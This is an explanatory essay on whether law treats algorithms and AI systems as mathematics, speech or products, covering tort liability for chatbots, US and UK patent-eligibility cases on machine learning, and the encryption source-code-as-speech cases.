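# How law classifies algorithms as mathematics, speech or products, and what this means for AI liability

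## The parts of an AI system and what a legal label decides

An algorithm is a finite procedure for computing a result, such as the steps of long division. Law has no single category for it. In a patent case, a US court may treat an algorithm as an abstract idea. Abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, cannot be patented. A court may also treat an algorithm as speech under the First Amendment, which limits how far the US government can restrict speech. In tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, an algorithm may count as a product, a service or information.

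The legal label can affect whether someone hurt by an AI system wins compensation. If a chatbot is a product, an injured user may be able to recover without proving that anyone was careless. If it is a service, the user usually has to prove carelessness, and if its words are protected speech, the Constitution may block the claim. Companies therefore contest the label. In October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One of its grounds was that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

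### Five things called "the algorithm"

People use the word "algorithm" for at least five different things, which causes some of the confusion about how the law classifies algorithms. Suppose a small company sells subscriptions to a chatbot that answers questions about home repair. The company licensed a language model from a large developer and built an application around it. A subscriber asks how to replace a ceiling light, the chatbot doesn't tell him to switch off the circuit, and he suffers a severe electric shock.

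The most basic part of the system is a **mathematical procedure** that turns the subscriber's words into numbers, multiplies and adds them repeatedly, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. During training, the developer ran a related procedure that adjusted the model to improve its predictions. A person with enough time could carry out either procedure on paper.

The **source code** is the text, in a programming language, that makes a computer carry out the procedure. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook separates these two layers into an "agent function", which is an abstract mathematical description, and an "agent program", which is a concrete implementation that runs on a physical system. The developer and the repair company each have their own code. A programmer can usually read source code and find the lines that do a particular job.

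That is much harder with the **weights**, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Nobody writes them by hand, and no line among them contains the advice about ceiling lights. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They proposed that an "AI model" consists of the trained weights and their architecture, the exact plan of operations for applying the weights to an input. Under their test, any other component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained numbers. A written instruction to the model therefore isn't part of it, but an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a licensed model to a special task, is. If the repair company had trained an adapter on its own manuals, the company and the original developer would both have been makers of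 the model.

The **output** is what the model produces for a given input, here the answer that omits the circuit breaker. The same weights can give different answers to the same question, because a setting called temperature affects how the system picks each word from the probabilities.

The last part is the **application** that the subscriber pays for. It includes the screen he types into, a database of repair manuals, filters that block some answers, and the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model. Sun and colleagues call this whole assembly the "AI system". Their definition agrees with Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, which states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems.

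These borders can decide who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had elicited the behaviour. Companies can also draw the borders in their own favour. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition firm, told privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of face data. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law.

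Commercial terms do not reliably distinguish a model from the system around it, since firms often sell a bundle of weights, filters and instructions as a "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers product-level safety filtering.

### What an injured person has to prove

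The subscriber's main options are negligence, strict product liability, and breach of contract or warranty. Judges in each US state have developed most of this law case by case, so the details vary, as RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* stresses, but the outlines are fairly stable.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. The duty does not depend on a contract. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, with narrower duties for emotional and reputational harm. The subscriber would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken, such as testing the chatbot on questions about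 wiring, and show that it would have prevented the shock. The two companies would hold much of the evidence for this.

Under **strict product liability**, the injured person does not have to prove that the seller was careless. The classic statement of this rule is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the rule and notes that the vast majority of states have adopted it. A business that sells a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition is liable for the resulting physical harm even if it "has exercised all possible care". The injured person does not need to have bought the product, so a houseguest who followed the chatbot's advice could also sue. But the product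 must reach the user without substantial change, and a developer might argue that the repair company's adapter and instructions had substantially changed its model.

Even under strict liability, the plaintiff has to prove causation, damage and, above all, a defect, because products can injure people while working exactly as they should. The teaching text on Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car with no known defect.

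In 1998 the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorted product defects into three kinds, each with its own standard. A Restatement does not bind a state's courts until they adopt it, but the categories are now widely used.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The Texas Supreme Court applied this definition in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI's chapter reproduces. The driver of a nearly new Ford truck had hit two parked cars, and the parties disputed whether the rear axle came loose before the collision or because of it. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions did not require a deviation from Ford's specifications or planned output. Without that requirement, jurors could have found the truck's design defective without hearing proof of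 a safer one. A copy of the weights that was corrupted on its way to the repair company's servers would have a manufacturing defect. The missing step about the circuit breaker probably would not qualify, since every subscriber uses the same weights and could have received the same answer.

A design defect is a flaw in the plan, which every unit shares. Under the 1998 text, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". For the chatbot, the alternative might be a filter that adds a safety step to any answer about wiring. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that this weighing of risk against utility is more like negligence than strict liability. This makes the product label less useful to the plaintiff, who must still argue about what was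 reasonable after establishing that a chatbot is a product. The label does widen the set of possible defendants, because the alternative design may be one that "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" could have adopted. The repair company could therefore be liable for a flaw in a model that it licensed and could not correct.

The remaining kind of defect is an inadequate instruction or warning. The plaintiff must show that a reasonable warning would have reduced the risk and that its absence caused the injury. In Florida, a plaintiff who did not read the product's warnings loses on causation.

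For a **contract or warranty** claim, the subscriber would have to show that the company made a promise, broke it and so caused him a loss. A warranty is a promise about quality that a seller may make expressly or the law may imply from the sale. According to Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, a seller can be liable when a product of insufficient quality injures a purchaser who used it in a reasonable way. Labels matter here because the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most state sales law, applies to goods. Jones Day's *Mitigating Product Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that mass-produced, off-the-shelf software counts as a good. A plaintiff may combine these theories. The Congressional Research Service (2014) also lists misrepresentation, which covers false statements about a product.

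English law starts from a similar place but offers less to the victim of a faulty chatbot. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on technology and English law, published a 130-page statement on AI harms in 2026. Under its approach, as summarised in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a contract will often allocate the risk, and where there is no contract, negligence often decides who pays. If there was neither negligence nor a promise of a particular result, the victim usually bears the loss, according to *UKJT consultation*, a note on the draft by the law firm CMS. The main exception is AI inside a tangible product, which is subject to strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The same bad advice could therefore lead to strict liability if it came from a voice assistant built into a power drill, but not if it came from a website.

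### What a motion to dismiss decides

Most American rulings on harm from chatbots decide a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a suit before either side has presented evidence. The judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the test in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot. The court draws all reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, but the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face". A judge need not accept a legal conclusion just because the plaintiff has stated it as a fact. Our subscriber would therefore have to say what was wrong with the chatbot and how that led to his injury, not merely that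 it was defective.

If the judge grants the motion, the claim ends there unless the plaintiff may amend it or wins an appeal. If the judge denies it, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, and the defendant can raise many of the same arguments again. The Dispatch notes that the Garcia order decided whether the case would move forward, not who was right. In that order, the Florida judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which is not a ruling that it is not speech.

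### Why one system can have several labels

The same software can be an idea in one courtroom and a product in another without contradiction, because the two categories serve different purposes. The American legal philosopher Felix Cohen made the general argument in a 1935 essay, excerpted in *A Lovely Little Legal Realist Rant*. He mocked the idea of a heaven for legal theorists, retelling a German jurist's dream in which concepts such as property and possession existed in perfect purity, with no connection to human life. Cohen thought a question such as "is this really a product?" has no answer until someone explains what will follow from calling it one.

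Florida's courts have taken this approach to strict liability. Section 402A refers to someone who "sells" a product and to harm to a "user or consumer". But the Florida Supreme Court extended the rule to injured bystanders in 1976 and to companies that lease products in 1994, because the reasons for holding manufacturers and sellers liable applied equally in those cases. The Garcia court cited both decisions before it considered whether an app could be a product.

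The main categories serve different purposes. Patent law concerns what one party may monopolise, because a patent lets its owner exclude everyone else from an invention. Free-speech law concerns what the government may restrict, and tort law concerns who should bear a loss that has already happened. The table lists the labels that follow from these concerns.

| Label | Question at stake | Who gains if it applies |
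|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (abstract idea) | May one party hold a patent on it? | Competitors and the public, who may use it freely |
| Speech | May the government restrict or penalise it, including through damages? | The company that produces or distributes it, and users who want to receive it |
| Product | Must a commercial seller pay for harm from a defect, even without carelessness? | The injured person |
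| Service | Must the injured person prove a lack of reasonable care? | The provider |
| Information | Can the ideas or words themselves count as a product defect? | Whoever wrote or supplied the content |

The labels mathematics, speech and product can all apply to the repair chatbot. A patent examiner might reject a claim to its training procedure as an abstract idea while a state court treats the chatbot application as a product, without the two decisions conflicting. The labels product, service and information do compete, because who bears the loss depends on which one the court applies. Defendants start with some advantage on that question. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025) notes that products traditionally had to be tangible and that courts often considered software a service. A court can still treat one feature of the system as a product and another as something else.

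A company that loses on every element of product liability may still argue that the First Amendment protects it, because an award of damages counts as a government restriction. Drawing on work by Kaminski and Jones, *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes two competing legal pictures of AI, one as a constitutionally protected speaker and the other, taken from consumer protection law, as a product. Courts can sometimes separate the two by looking at one feature at a time, but *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that this fails when the words themselves are the harm, because the law then has no clear basis for telling product from speech. The ceiling-light case comes close to that. A lawyer could describe the defect as a missing filter, which belongs to the application, or as a missing sentence, which belongs to the output. That choice may determine which body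 of law applies.

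## The patent test that treats algorithms as abstract ideas

A US patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what its owner may stop others from making, using or selling. Section 101 of the Patent Act allows a patent on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". An algorithm is a process in the ordinary sense, but the Supreme Court has interpreted the section to exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Other sections of the Act also require the invention to be new and not obvious, and the application to describe it well enough for others to reproduce it.

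### Three cases about mathematics

The Supreme Court's *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) concerned a method for converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to pure binary. In binary-coded decimal, each decimal digit becomes its own group of four binary digits, so 53 is 0101 0011, a 5 followed by a 3. In pure binary, each position is worth twice the position to its right, so 53 is 110101, which is 32 + 16 + 4 + 1.

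The method in the inventors' claim 13 converts one form to the other without ordinary multiplication. The computer starts with the 3 (0011) as a running total and reads the 5 (0101) one digit at a time, from the right. For each 1 it reads, it adds a 1 to the total one place to the left of that position and another 1 three places to the left.

| Digit read from 0101 | Amount added | Running total |
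|---|---|---|
| 1 (first from the right) | 1010, or 10 | 1101, or 13 |
| 0 (second) | nothing | 1101, or 13 |
| 1 (third) | 101000, or 40 | 110101, or 53 |
| 0 (fourth) | nothing | 110101, or 53 |

The method works because ten is eight plus two. Moving a binary number one place to the left doubles it, and moving it three places multiplies it by eight, so adding both results multiplies the number by ten. For the 5, the two results are 10 and 40, which add up to 50.

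The Patent Office rejected the claims, a specialist appeals court upheld them, and the Supreme Court sided with the Patent Office. Justice William Douglas objected that the claims covered the conversion in any general-purpose digital computer and for any purpose, from running a train to checking drivers' licences. He reasoned that the formula had no substantial practical use outside digital computers, so a patent on using it in a computer "in practical effect would be a patent on the algorithm itself".

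Douglas compared the claims to one the Court had refused Samuel Morse in the 1850s. Morse had a valid patent on his telegraph, but he also claimed every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance. That would have let him block a later inventor who found a simpler and cheaper method that used no part of his. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Douglas added that the Court was not banning program patents altogether, and that Congress was better placed to decide whether to allow them.

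In the Supreme Court's *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the inventor had tried to avoid the problem by claiming his formula for one industry only. Oil refineries monitor temperature, pressure and flow during chemical processing, and an alarm may sound when a reading passes a set limit. A fixed limit suits steady operation but may not suit start-up, when conditions are changing. Flook's method recalculated the limit at intervals:

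B₁ = B₀ × (1 − F) + PVL × F

updated alarm limit = B₁ + K

B₀ is the old "alarm base", which starts at whatever reading the operator considers normal, and B₁ is the new one. PVL is the present reading, F is a weighting between 0 and 1, and K is a margin of safety. The Court worked through an example with a base of 400 degrees, a reading of 425, a weighting of 0.8 and a margin of 50. The new base is (0.2 × 400) + (0.8 × 425) = 420 degrees, which is also the starting point for the next update. The alarm limit is the base plus the margin, so it rises from 450 degrees to 470.

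The Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that others could still use Flook's formula outside the petrochemical and oil-refining industries. But he wrote that a competent drafter could attach a practical last step to almost any formula, and that adding a final step applying the Pythagorean theorem to surveying would not have made the theorem patentable. He therefore treated the formula as if everyone already knew it, and looked for an invention in the rest of the claim. He found none, because chemical monitoring, alarms and computerised recalculation were all familiar. Flook's application also did not explain how to choose the weighting or the margin of safety. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, objected that the majority was testing for novelty, which other sections of the Act already cover.

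Three years later the Court went the other way, by five votes to four. The inventors in the Supreme Court's *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) had a process for curing synthetic rubber in a heated mould. The right curing time, v, depends on the temperature in the mould, Z, through a relationship that the industry had long used, the Arrhenius equation. The Court gave it as:

ln v = CZ + x

C is a constant for the batch of rubber and x a constant for the shape of the mould. Manufacturers knew the equation but, according to the inventors, could not measure Z precisely. The press cooled whenever workers opened it to load more rubber, and how much it cooled depended on how long it stayed open. Manufacturers therefore had to estimate the curing time, and some of the rubber came out overcured or undercured. The new process continuously measured the temperature inside the closed mould and fed it to a computer,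 which kept recalculating v. When the elapsed time matched the calculated time, the computer signalled a device to open the press.

Justice William Rehnquist relied on what the claim did as a whole in finding that the rubber process passed. The process started with raw rubber and ended with a finished product, and other people remained free to use the Arrhenius equation outside that sequence of steps. Flook's claim had failed, and it ended with a number, the alarm limit. The originality of the mathematics cannot explain the different outcomes, because the Court had assumed that Flook's formula was new, while the Arrhenius equation was old.

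Rehnquist also wrote that courts should not divide a claim into old and new elements and then ignore the old ones. The Court had done something close to that with Flook's claim. Stevens, now dissenting, saw the rubber process as only a better way to calculate when to open a press. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and only two of the nine justices, Byron White and Lewis Powell, were in the majority both times.

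### The two steps of Alice, applied to machine learning

The current test comes from the Supreme Court's *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014). Alice Corporation held patents on a computerised way of reducing the risk that only one side of a financial trade pays what it owes. In the patented method, a trusted intermediary keeps "shadow" copies of each party's accounts, updates them through the day, allows only the trades that a party can cover, and tells the banks at the end of the day which payments to make.

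A court applying *Alice* first decides whether the claim focuses on a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it does, the court looks at the remaining elements, separately and in combination, for an "inventive concept" that makes the claim significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. Alice's claims failed both steps. Using an intermediary to settle trades was a long-established commercial practice, and the computer only kept records, adjusted balances and sent instructions, as any computer could. Claims that described the same scheme as a computer system, with a "data storage unit" and a "communications controller", failed too. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that if such claims were allowed, anyone could claim a principle of physical or social science by reciting a computer set up to apply it.

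In *Alice*, the Court also explained that the claims in *Diehr*, the rubber case, were eligible "because they improved an existing technological process", not because they used a computer. But Thomas declined to define an abstract idea. The category extends beyond mathematics, since it includes hedging and settlement. The Court put Alice's scheme in it simply because the scheme resembled the hedging method it had rejected in 2010.

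In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, applied the test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) reprints the opinion and the patent claims. The company makes scheduling software for television and live events. One use of the software is to create "network maps", which set the programme each local station shows at a given time. The company counted more than a million possible maps for each week, given 272 National Football League games in a season and about 200 regional markets.

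Recentive sued Fox for infringing four patents. Two covered network maps, and the other two covered schedules for events such as concert tours. The main scheduling claim had these steps:

- collect details such as venue availability and ticket prices, along with targets such as attendance or profit
- train a neural network or a support vector machine (an older kind of learning model) on past events, repeatedly, to find how the details relate to the targets
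- take a user's details and priorities for future events, and have the trained model generate a schedule
- detect changes in real time, feed them to the model and update the schedule

At the first step of *Alice*, Judge Timothy Dyk found that the claims focused on an abstract idea, the use of generic machine learning in a particular setting. The patents described using "any suitable machine learning technique". Recentive argued that its repeated training and real-time updating made the claims more than a use of generic machine learning. Dyk answered that both are inherent in machine learning, as Recentive's lawyers had told the trial court. Every model learns from selected data, and retraining one on concert dates does not change how it learns. The claims did not describe any steps for improving the learning technology itself.

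Being the first to use machine learning for scheduling also did not make Recentive's claims eligible. The Federal Circuit had long held that confining an abstract idea to one field does not make it less abstract, and Flook had the same problem with his claim, which was limited to oil refining. Doing a human scheduler's work faster was not enough either. At the second step, Recentive argued that its inventive concept was using machine learning to produce optimised schedules from live data, but Dyk replied that this was the abstract idea itself.

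The court upheld the suit's dismissal, which came before any evidence was heard, but its holding covers only patents that do no more than apply generic machine learning to new data "without disclosing improvements to the machine learning models". Dyk wrote that machine learning may lead to patentable improvements in technology, and he left open how large or how specific an improvement has to be. He also distinguished *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), which had upheld claims to a specific computer technique for animating characters' lips in time with speech. Human animators did not work that way, so the computer did more than speed up their method.

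The home-repair company from the previous section would probably lose under this rule if it tried to patent training a language model on repair manuals. Its adapter might be valuable, original and difficult to build, but the claim would still describe ordinary training on new material. The developer that supplied the underlying model would have a better chance if it had found a new training method.

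In July 2025, the full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case. Recentive had argued in its request, summarised in Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, that the judges were confusing eligibility with other requirements. It said they were testing for novelty when they demanded a model unknown in earlier work, and that their demand for steps explaining the improvement tested whether the patent taught readers enough to carry it out.

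### A training method that passed

The US Patent and Trademark Office reached a different result in September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*. According to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025), Google filed the application in January 2019. It addressed "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns a new task loses its ability to do an old one. This happens because both tasks depend on the same weights, so training for the new task overwrites values used for the old one. Google claimed a way of adjusting the weights to improve performance on the second task while protecting performance on the first. One general way to do this is to estimate how much each weight matters to the old task and make the important ones harder to change.

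The office's appeal board had rejected the claims as abstract, but a review panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, vacated that rejection. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), a memo to patent examiners, sets out the panel's reasoning. The panel agreed that the claims recited a mathematical concept. But it found that the application described improvements in how the model itself works, including less forgetting, lower storage needs and a simpler system, and that the claims reflected these improvements. It therefore concluded that the claims as a whole were a practical application of the mathematics.

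In November the office made the decision binding on its own examiners and judges (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). In December Kim added it to the examiners' manual as an example of an eligible improvement. An application that relies on an improvement to a model must give enough detail for a specialist to recognise the improvement, and the claim must include the steps that produce it.

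*Desjardins* and *Recentive* are compatible on their facts, because Recentive used standard training for a new task, whereas Google changed the training itself. It is less clear whether *Desjardins* fits with *Flook*. Weights are numbers, Google's method is a better way of calculating them, and the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote to *Flook* that an improved method of calculation is unpatentable "even when tied to a specific end use". The patent office answers that better weights make the machine work better. It draws on *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit held that software can improve a computer just as hardware can. That answer is persuasive as engineering, but the Federal Circuit does not have to follow the office on eligibility. Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026) called *Desjardins* a "paradigm shift", which it is inside the office, but a patent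 granted under it could still fail in court.

Google did not win its patent that day, because the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points out. The firm also noted that the owner of a patent on a training method would have difficulty detecting a competitor's use of it.

### Programs "as such" in Europe and Britain

Europe's exclusion is written into Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, which lists mathematical methods, computer programs, and schemes for doing business among the things that are not inventions. The exclusion applies only to the extent that a patent relates to these things "as such".

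Under the European Patent Office's (EPO) reading of "as such", a claim that includes any technical equipment, even an ordinary computer, escapes the exclusion. The harder test is obviousness, where the office counts only features that help solve a technical problem. Under its examination guidelines, the office treats neural networks as mathematical in themselves, but accepts that one makes a technical contribution when a heart monitor uses it to identify irregular heartbeats. Sorting documents by their text alone does not qualify. Recentive's scheduling claims would probably have passed the European exclusion because they ran on a computer, then failed for obviousness because higher ratings and ticket sales are commercial aims.

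British courts used a stricter approach for two decades. Under a 2006 decision, *Aerotel*, they identified what the inventor had contributed and asked whether all of it fell within the list of exclusions. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that approach in February 2026, in *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents*. Emotional Perception's system recommends music using a neural network trained on pairs of tracks. Training adjusts the network's weights until the similarity it calculates from measurable properties of the sound matches the similarity between people's descriptions of the tracks. The network can then suggest a track with a similar mood even if nobody has described it.

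The lower courts had disagreed about whether the exclusion for computer programs covered this neural network. The High Court held in 2023 that it did not, because no human had programmed the behaviour that the network learned. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that the weights are a set of instructions that make a computer process information in a particular way, and that it makes no difference that training produced them. The Supreme Court agreed that a neural network is a program, but adopted the European reading of "as such", under which the claims were not to a program as such because they involved computer hardware. The court sent the application back to the UK Intellectual Property Office to consider the remaining requirements, so the company had won on eligibility but did not yet have a patent.

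A trained network can therefore count as a "program" under British patent law and still be eligible for a patent. The US and European systems often refuse the same applications, but at different stages. An American judge can end a patent suit at the start by ruling the patent ineligible, as in *Recentive*, while a European examiner usually has to compare the invention with earlier technology.

### The case for and against the exclusion

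The main argument for the exclusion is that mathematics is raw material for other inventors. The Supreme Court said in *Alice* that a patent on a basic tool may prevent more innovation than it encourages. This is convincing for Benson's claims, which would have covered a conversion useful in almost any computer program. It also has some force against Recentive. A claim covering any neural network or support vector machine that follows its steps would have applied to competitors who built much better scheduling models, even though the company is right that it was not trying to monopolise machine learning. Those competitors would have been in the same position as the later telegraph inventor whom the Court wanted to protect from Morse.

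A patent is also a bargain in which the inventor teaches the public something in exchange for a temporary monopoly. Judge Dyk relied on this principle in *Recentive*. An inventor who names a goal and tells the reader to apply any suitable technique teaches the public little.

The main argument against the exclusion is that other rules already limit patents. If Recentive's idea was obvious, an examiner could reject it on that ground after looking at what schedulers and programmers were doing at the time. Stewart made this point in his *Flook* dissent, and the patent office returned to it in *Desjardins*. IPWatchdog's *Squires' Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) quotes the panel, which called the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure the "traditional and appropriate tools" for limiting patents. Those rules depend on evidence about earlier technology,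 while the abstract-idea test depends much more on how broadly a judge chooses to describe the claim. A judge could, for example, describe Diehr's process broadly enough to make it a calculation of cooking time.

Recentive Analytics made two further arguments to the Supreme Court. The first was that much progress in AI comes from adapting known techniques to new data and constraints, so allowing patents only for better models leaves most practical work unprotected. The second was that firms that cannot patent their methods will keep them secret. A firm that keeps its method secret avoids publishing it in a patent application, but competitors are free to discover the same method and use it.

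The exclusion of abstract ideas is easiest to defend when a patent claims only a formula, and hardest when it claims a specific technique that a competitor could design around. Many of the claims in between could be judged under the obviousness rules, as they are in Europe, although companies accused of infringing weak patents would then face longer and more expensive lawsuits.

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced in May 2025, would replace all the judge-made exceptions with a shorter statutory list. A mathematical formula would remain ineligible on its own, but not as part of a claimed process or machine. A business process would be eligible only if people could not practically carry it out without a machine. Courts would also have to decide eligibility without considering whether any part of the claim was new or conventional. Recentive's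 claims would have had a good chance of being eligible under the bill, since no scheduler could train a neural network by hand, and the dispute would then have been about whether the claims were obvious.

### What the patent label leaves undecided

Flook's formula shows why patent eligibility has no bearing on safety. Suppose a refinery uses the Court's example settings, and a fault raises the temperature in a vessel by 40 degrees between updates.

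| Reading (degrees) | Alarm limit in force when the reading arrives |
|---|---|
| 440 | 450 |
| 480 | 482 |
| 520 | 520.4 |
| 560 | 560.1 |
| 600 | 600.02 |

The alarm limit rises just ahead of the temperature, so the alarm never sounds. A fixed limit of 450 degrees would have set it off at the second reading. If the vessel then burst and burned a worker, the worker could sue the refinery for choosing an unsafe weighting, or the supplier of the control system for a defective design. Neither could use the Supreme Court's holding that the formula was unpatentable as a defense. Section 101 governs what an inventor "may obtain a patent" for, and no rule of tort law exempts a method because it cannot be patented under that section.

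Patent law excludes formulas to keep them free for everyone to use, but that doesn't excuse using them carelessly. Anyone may use the law of gravity to design a bridge, and they can still be liable if a careless design makes it fall. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to treat a risk-scoring algorithm as a product, but it relied on product liability law, not patent law.

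A patent doesn't decide a liability claim in the injured person's favour either. The rubber process in Diehr was eligible for a patent as a "process", but a process for making something is not necessarily a product that anyone sells. Similarly, a patent on a training method does not make the resulting chatbot a product in tort law. Patent examiners also do not certify that an invention is safe.

A company might tell the patent office that its model is a technical improvement and later tell a tort court that the same model is pure expression. Judicial estoppel is the doctrine that comes closest to forbidding this. It stops a party from winning with one position and then profiting from the opposite one. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court listed the main considerations: whether the later position clearly contradicts the earlier one, whether the party persuaded a court to accept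 the earlier one, and whether the change would give it an unfair advantage.

A company would usually survive the first of these, because its two statements concern different parts of the system. A patent on training covers how the developer obtains the weights, while a free-speech defence normally concerns the output. Both descriptions can be accurate. In *McRO*, the patented method was a technical process that produced animated characters talking. A newspaper is likewise speech, even though a machine prints it.

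The positions conflict when they concern the same component. Suppose the developer of the home-repair chatbot patents a filter that detects dangerous electrical advice, describing it to the patent office as a technical fix for a known fault in language models. After the subscriber's electric shock, the developer argues that leaving the filter out was an editorial choice about what to say. Estoppel might still fail. The developer could reply that one component can be both technical and editorial, that courts usually apply the doctrine to facts and not to legal labels, and that an examiner is not a court, although some courts extend the doctrine to agency proceedings. If the office had not granted the patent, the developer could also reply that its earlier position never succeeded.

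The patent file would hurt the developer more as evidence. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, and this file would show that the developer knew about the fault and had a remedy. The subscriber's lawyer could use the developer's knowledge to argue negligence, and the remedy to prove the reasonable alternative design that a defect claim often requires. Google's *Desjardins* application is a milder example. It describes how training a model on a new task can damage what the model learned before. If a developer retrained a chatbot on new material and it stopped giving safety warnings, a published application like this would make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the change.

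## Source code and model weights as speech

Patent law keeps an algorithm free for others to use by preventing any one party from owning it. The law also protects the freedom to publish an algorithm without the government's permission, through the First Amendment. Programmers began to rely on the First Amendment in the 1990s, when US export controls treated encryption software much like weapons. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it, so the author needed a licence first.

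### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two C programs, and later in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. He sued in 1995, and the next year Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code is speech. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, describes her ruling as the first of its kind.

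The government then moved the controls to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, exporters needed a licence to send encryption source code abroad on a floppy disk, but not to send the same code in a printed book. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. There was no deadline for a decision once an application reached the President, and no court could review a refusal.

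In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She concluded that source code was expression, based on evidence that cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely, test them and let colleagues check them. She left open the status of object code, the strings of 1s and 0s that a computer executes. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes showed it to each other.

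People often cite this opinion for the idea that code is speech, but it is not binding precedent. Four months later, Chief Judge Hug withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel. In 2003 she ruled for the government because Bernstein no longer had standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue over.

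The ruling in the other encryption case, *Junger v. Daley*, still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export licence. Writing for the Sixth Circuit in 2000, Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Martin wrote that what the code can do matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

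Judges Fletcher and Martin reached similar results, but Fletcher looked at how cryptographers used source code, while Martin relied on what source code can express in general. That difference mattered 26 years later in a case about 3D-printable guns.

### Separating the message from the function

In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had to apply these ideas to a program that people mainly wanted to run. Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could decrypt them. A program called DeCSS broke the encryption, which let users copy films and share them. Eric Corley posted DeCSS on the website of his hacker magazine, and the studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools for breaking such encryption.

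The court in *Universal v. Corley* first found that DeCSS communicated to people, because a programmer could read the program and learn from it. The court included object code, which experienced programmers can also read, and observed that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would still be a novel. Needing a computer does not disqualify a program as speech, just as needing an oven does not disqualify a recipe.

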